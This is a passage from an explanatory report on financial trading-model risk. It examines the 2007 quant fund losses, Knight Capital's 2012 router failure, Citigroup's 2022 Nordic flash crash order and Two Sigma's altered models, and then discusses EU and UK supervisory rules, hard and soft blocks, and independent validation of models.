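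Khandani and Lo suggest that at least one large fund had to sell quickly, perhaps to cover losses on mortgage investments. Its sales pushed down the prices of shares that similar funds owned, and its repurchases pushed up the prices of shares those funds had sold short. Khandani and Lo illustrate this with funds that buy every share with an odd identification number and sell short every share with an even one. If one of those funds liquidates, the others lose money, even though the rule has nothing to do with any company's value.

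The losses depended on who else held the model's positions, so neither reading the rule nor a faithful explanation of each trade would have revealed the danger. Both describe only how the model chooses its positions. Replaying the previous hedge-fund crisis, in August 1998, would have been falsely reassuring, because the simulated strategy showed no sign of stress then. A useful scenario would have needed to include another fund selling the same positions, and its size would have been a guess.

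The one warning in the strategy's results was a fall in its average daily return, before trading costs, from 1.38 per cent in 1995 to 0.13 per cent in 2007. Khandani and Lo think that funds borrowed more to make up for such declines. A limit on borrowing would have reduced the losses even if nobody had foreseen their cause.

They stress that all of this is tentative because they had no access to the funds' records. Their follow-up under the same title, Khandani and Lo (2008), used data on individual transactions and concluded that the selling began in July. It also found signs that traders who normally buy from hurried sellers withdrew money from the market from 8 August. The 2007 paper had assumed that some insiders knew what had happened, but the follow-up suggests that even the people directly involved may not have been fully aware of the wider situation. A manager could have understood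 her own model very well without knowing about this risk.

### Old code at Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012 the US broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million through an error in its order router, a program that splits customers' orders and sends the pieces to exchanges. The US securities regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reported in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) that a technician had failed to copy new code to one of the router's eight servers. That server still held Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the setting that had once switched on Power Peg, so the same order started the new function on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth.

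Power Peg originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when an order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest the old function. On the eighth server, a customer's order for 100 shares would therefore keep producing new orders after Knight had bought all 100. The router made 4 million trades from 212 customer orders in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and $3.15 billion of short positions.

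An explanation of any one trade would have looked normal, because the router bought the share to fill a customer's order, as it did in the correct trades that morning. Reading the new code would not have revealed the fault either, because the code was sound and the eighth server was not running it. Sending a test order to every server before the market opened would have exposed the fault. If Knight had tested only one server, chosen at random, it would have had a one-in-eight chance of finding it.

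Several simple controls would have reduced the damage. Knight did not compare the orders leaving the router with those entering it. The unwanted shares collected in an account with a $2 million limit, but exceeding the limit did not stop any orders. The screen where senior staff watched the positions grow did not show the limits.

Starting at about 8:01 that morning, before the market opened at 9:30, Knight's systems sent staff 97 e-mails that referred to the router and identified an error described as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. The SEC later imposed a $12 million penalty and required an independent review of the firm's controls.

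### A mistyped order at Citigroup

On 2 May 2022 a trader at Citigroup's London securities firm meant to sell $58 million of shares but entered a basket worth $444 billion, about 7,700 times as much. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises large UK banks and investment firms, found that the order set off 711 warnings in a single pop-up window, which showed 18 lines at a time (*Final Notice*, 2024). Of these warnings, 65 were hard blocks, which a trader cannot override. The rest were soft blocks, which the trader could dismiss without reading.

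Orders worth $196 billion then reached the program that splits and executes large orders. (The FCA, which regulates conduct in UK markets, gives the figure as $189 billion.) The program's automatic controls suspended 242 orders worth $163 billion. The program sold $1.4 billion of shares on European exchanges before the trader noticed the mistake and cancelled the order, about 15 minutes after entering it. Several European share indices moved sharply at the same time, an episode now known as the Nordic flash crash. The two regulators fined the firm a total of about £61.6 million.

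The execution program worked correctly, selling a large order in pieces. A faithful explanation of any single sale would have cited the size of the original order, which would have helped only if someone had recognised that size as absurd. The firm's monitoring staff had this information on a screen showing 284 messages, each reporting an order above $25 million and all linked to one trader. The usual team was on holiday, and the person covering for it did not raise the alarm. During the sale, the covering desk searched news services for the reason prices were moving, unaware that its own firm was selling.

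A hard block on the total value of a basket would have stopped the order immediately. Citigroup's New York desk had used one for about nine years, but the London desk had only a soft block, set at $100 million. The soft block did produce a warning, at the bottom of the list of 711, but it was that the basket's value could not be calculated because market data was missing.

Another control suspended trading in a share when its price moved by a set percentage. Staff raised that threshold from 5 to 15 per cent in March 2020, during the turbulence of the pandemic, and nobody reviewed it until after the incident. With the higher threshold, selling could continue even if a large sale pushed a share down by 10 per cent, a fall that would previously have halted trading.

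The PRA also criticised the firm for testing each system separately instead of following an order through all of them. A tester who entered an obviously oversized basket into a test copy of the whole chain could have seen how much of it would reach an exchange.

An earlier error at the same firm shows how much an explanation of one order can leave out. In May 2018 a client wanted it to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares at the closing price, so that the two trades would cancel out. The exchange rejected both orders as too large. Staff resubmitted part of the purchase but did not see the alert about the sale in time. Without the sale to offset it, the purchase pushed up the price, and the firm lost $2.7 million when the price fell back. An explanation of the purchase would have revealed the mistake only if it also mentioned the missing sale.

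### Altered models at Two Sigma

In 2025 the SEC settled a case with the investment firm Two Sigma over changes to its models. According to the SEC, employees had recognised weaknesses in some of the firm's investment models by March 2019, but the firm did not address them until August 2023. One employee made unauthorised changes to more than a dozen models, which altered the firm's investment decisions. Two Sigma repaid $165 million to the affected funds and accounts and agreed to pay $90 million in penalties.

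An explanation of an altered model can be perfectly faithful without showing that the model was altered. If someone changes the investor's dislike of risk (γ) in the $100 million fund's model from 10 to 8, the formula puts 15.6 per cent of the fund in the share instead of 12.5 at a weekly volatility of 4 per cent. The position limit cuts both figures to 5 per cent, so the fund places the same $2 million order as before, and a readable copy of the approved model still predicts it correctly.

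The volatility at which the fund starts to sell has risen from 8.2 to 9.1 per cent. At 8.5 per cent, the approved model would sell about $230,000 of shares, while the altered one would buy about $460,000. The firm could catch the change by running a fixed set of scenarios every night and comparing the positions with those of the approved model. At least one scenario would need a volatility above 6.3 per cent, because below that level the position limit makes both models take the same position.

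Restricting who can change the model and recording every change would be simpler. This control also catches changes that none of the scenarios reach, and it works equally well for a linear formula and a neural network.

Machine learning played no part in the errors at Knight or Citigroup. The funds of 2007 have not disclosed whether they used it, but the simulated strategy lost money in the same way without it. The case against Two Sigma concerned control of its models, regardless of their type. These cases therefore show little about how opaque, trained models fail in use, but they do show that a program simple enough to read can still surprise the people who run it.

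### What supervisors require

In the European Union, trading counts as algorithmic if a program sets any part of an order, such as its timing, price or quantity, even when a person approves the order afterwards. The regulation RTS 6 contains most of the detailed duties. In a non-binding briefing from February 2026, ESMA (2026), the EU's securities regulator, advises national supervisors on how to apply them.

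RTS 6 requires compliance staff to have at least a general understanding of how the firm's algorithms work, though it does not mention AI. ESMA concludes from this that the algorithms should be explainable, and that firms must be able to explain adequately how AI affects their decisions. ESMA's briefing sets no test for adequacy. A firm could present an attribution chart like the one that made volatility look minor in the calm/turbulent model. A supervisor could instead ask compliance staff to predict the model's positions, then run the model to check their predictions.

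The official stress test requires a firm to show that its systems can process twice the highest volume of messages and trades of the previous six months. This is a sensible check on capacity, but it does not examine whether the orders make sense. Capacity was clearly not the problem at Knight, whose router sent out millions of orders in 45 minutes.

Article 5 of RTS 6 separately requires a firm's tests to ensure that an algorithm keeps working effectively in stressed markets and does not contribute to disorderly trading. This duty is closer to scenario analysis, though how much a test reveals depends on the scenarios the firm chooses.

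Firms must also retest after any material change, and ESMA lists retraining a machine-learning component as an example of a change that should prompt them to consider retesting. It warns that many small recalibrations can add up to a large change that nobody has tested. Suppose a firm retests only when a new version makes positions more than 5 per cent larger than the previous version did. Ten monthly updates of 3 per cent each would make positions 34 per cent larger without triggering a test. If the firm instead compared each version with the last one it had tested, the second update would trigger a test.

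Every year the firm must review and validate its algorithms, controls and governance. The risk-management function leads the review, and senior management approves the result. ESMA wants supervisors to check how the review takes account of AI. The EU's AI Act adds little for most trading models because it does not currently classify AI-based algorithmic trading as high-risk. The list of high-risk uses comes up for review each year.

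A firm that buys its algorithm from a supplier remains fully responsible for it. ESMA expects the firm to understand the algorithm adequately, have access to its test records and be able to switch it off without the supplier's consent. A fund that trades with another company's language model could find this difficult. The fund can stop using the model, but it may have no access to the supplier's tests and no warning of a new version. The fund's most practical way to learn how the model behaves is then to run its own scenarios.

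In the UK, the PRA expects firms to test algorithms and risk controls before using them, revalidate them periodically, and keep inventories and documentation. The US market access rule, as the SEC applied it to Knight, requires brokers that connect directly to exchanges to have controls designed to prevent erroneous orders and orders above pre-set financial limits. Brokers must also describe those controls in writing and review them regularly, and the chief executive must certify compliance. These duties concern the orders that leave the firm, so a broker can meet them without knowing why a client's model generated an order.

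### People as a safeguard

A person's approval is a weak safeguard if they can give it without looking. The trader at Citigroup dismissed hundreds of warnings in one window, much as participants in experiments skipped the explanations they were given. ESMA therefore treats approval as one layer of protection among several. It says firms must have hard blocks that traders cannot override, and that any change to these blocks should involve the risk and compliance functions. For soft blocks, it recommends requiring traders to take an active step to proceed, such as re-entering the order's details.

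ESMA says the limits should apply to the original order as well as to the pieces a program splits it into. Otherwise, a $10 million order could go through as 100 pieces of $100,000, each below the limit for a single order.

Hard blocks catch errors of size, price and speed even when nobody understands the model, but they can't detect a poor decision of ordinary size. The $100 million fund's position limit keeps it from putting more than $5 million into one company. It would still allow a smaller purchase based on a misread earnings report. Someone has to know what the model should be doing to catch that kind of mistake.

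In the Bank of England's 2024 survey of financial firms, 34 per cent said they completely understood the AI they used, and 46 per cent said they understood it partially. The survey covers finance in general, so the figures for trading models may differ. The figures are also self-reported. A firm that can list a model's inputs might sincerely claim complete understanding, even if nobody there could say what the model would do in a crash.

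Internal reviews can also be too generous. A score based on the controls a desk already has can be high even when the most important control is missing. In June 2018 Citigroup's internal auditors gave a score of 79 per cent for the overall effectiveness of controls in the business that later placed the mistaken order, and noted an improving trend. They had tested 19 controls and found design faults in four. Four years later, the London desk still had no hard block on the value of a basket.

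### What an outside investor can find out

Investors usually see much less than supervisors do. The validation reports and test records that EU rules require are for the firm's management and its supervisor. Khandani and Lo note that disclosing a hedge fund's strategy would harm its investors, and even they, as specialists, had to work from published returns and an imitation of the strategy. An official order gives a much fuller account, but only after something has gone wrong.

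A fund's returns show some of its past behaviour, such as how closely it has followed the market, but they are a poor guide to rare events. The simulated strategy's daily returns in 2006 implied that it would almost never lose 6.85 per cent in three days, yet it did so in the summer of 2007.

An investor can still ask for information that does not give away the strategy. For example, a fund could disclose its limits on borrowing and on single holdings, who may change the model, and how it tests a new version. It could also report, in broad ranges, how its positions and losses changed in standard scenarios. But the investor would have to trust the fund's own tests.

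An independent validator could check them under a confidentiality agreement. The fund would give the validator a copy of its model, and the investor would propose the scenarios. If she asked what the $100 million fund would do at a volatility of 8.5 per cent, the validator could answer that it would sell, without revealing the exact threshold. But the number of questions would need a limit, because eight such answers are enough to estimate the threshold closely.

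The validator would also have to confirm that the fund trades on the model it handed over. It could run recorded inputs through its copy of the model and compare the copy's orders with those the fund placed. This check could have caught the altered models at Two Sigma, and a similar comparison for each of Knight's servers would have found the one with the old code. For a language-model agent, the validator would need to compare the real orders with the range of orders produced by many runs.

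After the 2022 incident, the PRA required Citigroup's firm to undergo a review by an outside expert, who identified missing controls, including some already used in other parts of the business. The expert knew what had gone wrong, however. A validator who examined the firm a year earlier might have overlooked the missing controls, especially if the test scenarios contained no mistyped orders.

A validator examining a single fund could not have measured the danger of August 2007, because it lay in other funds' positions. A supervisor could collect those positions in confidence and ask each fund how it would respond if the others sold. Khandani and Lo doubt that anyone could map the links between funds without more regulatory oversight, because the industry protects its strategies as trade secrets.
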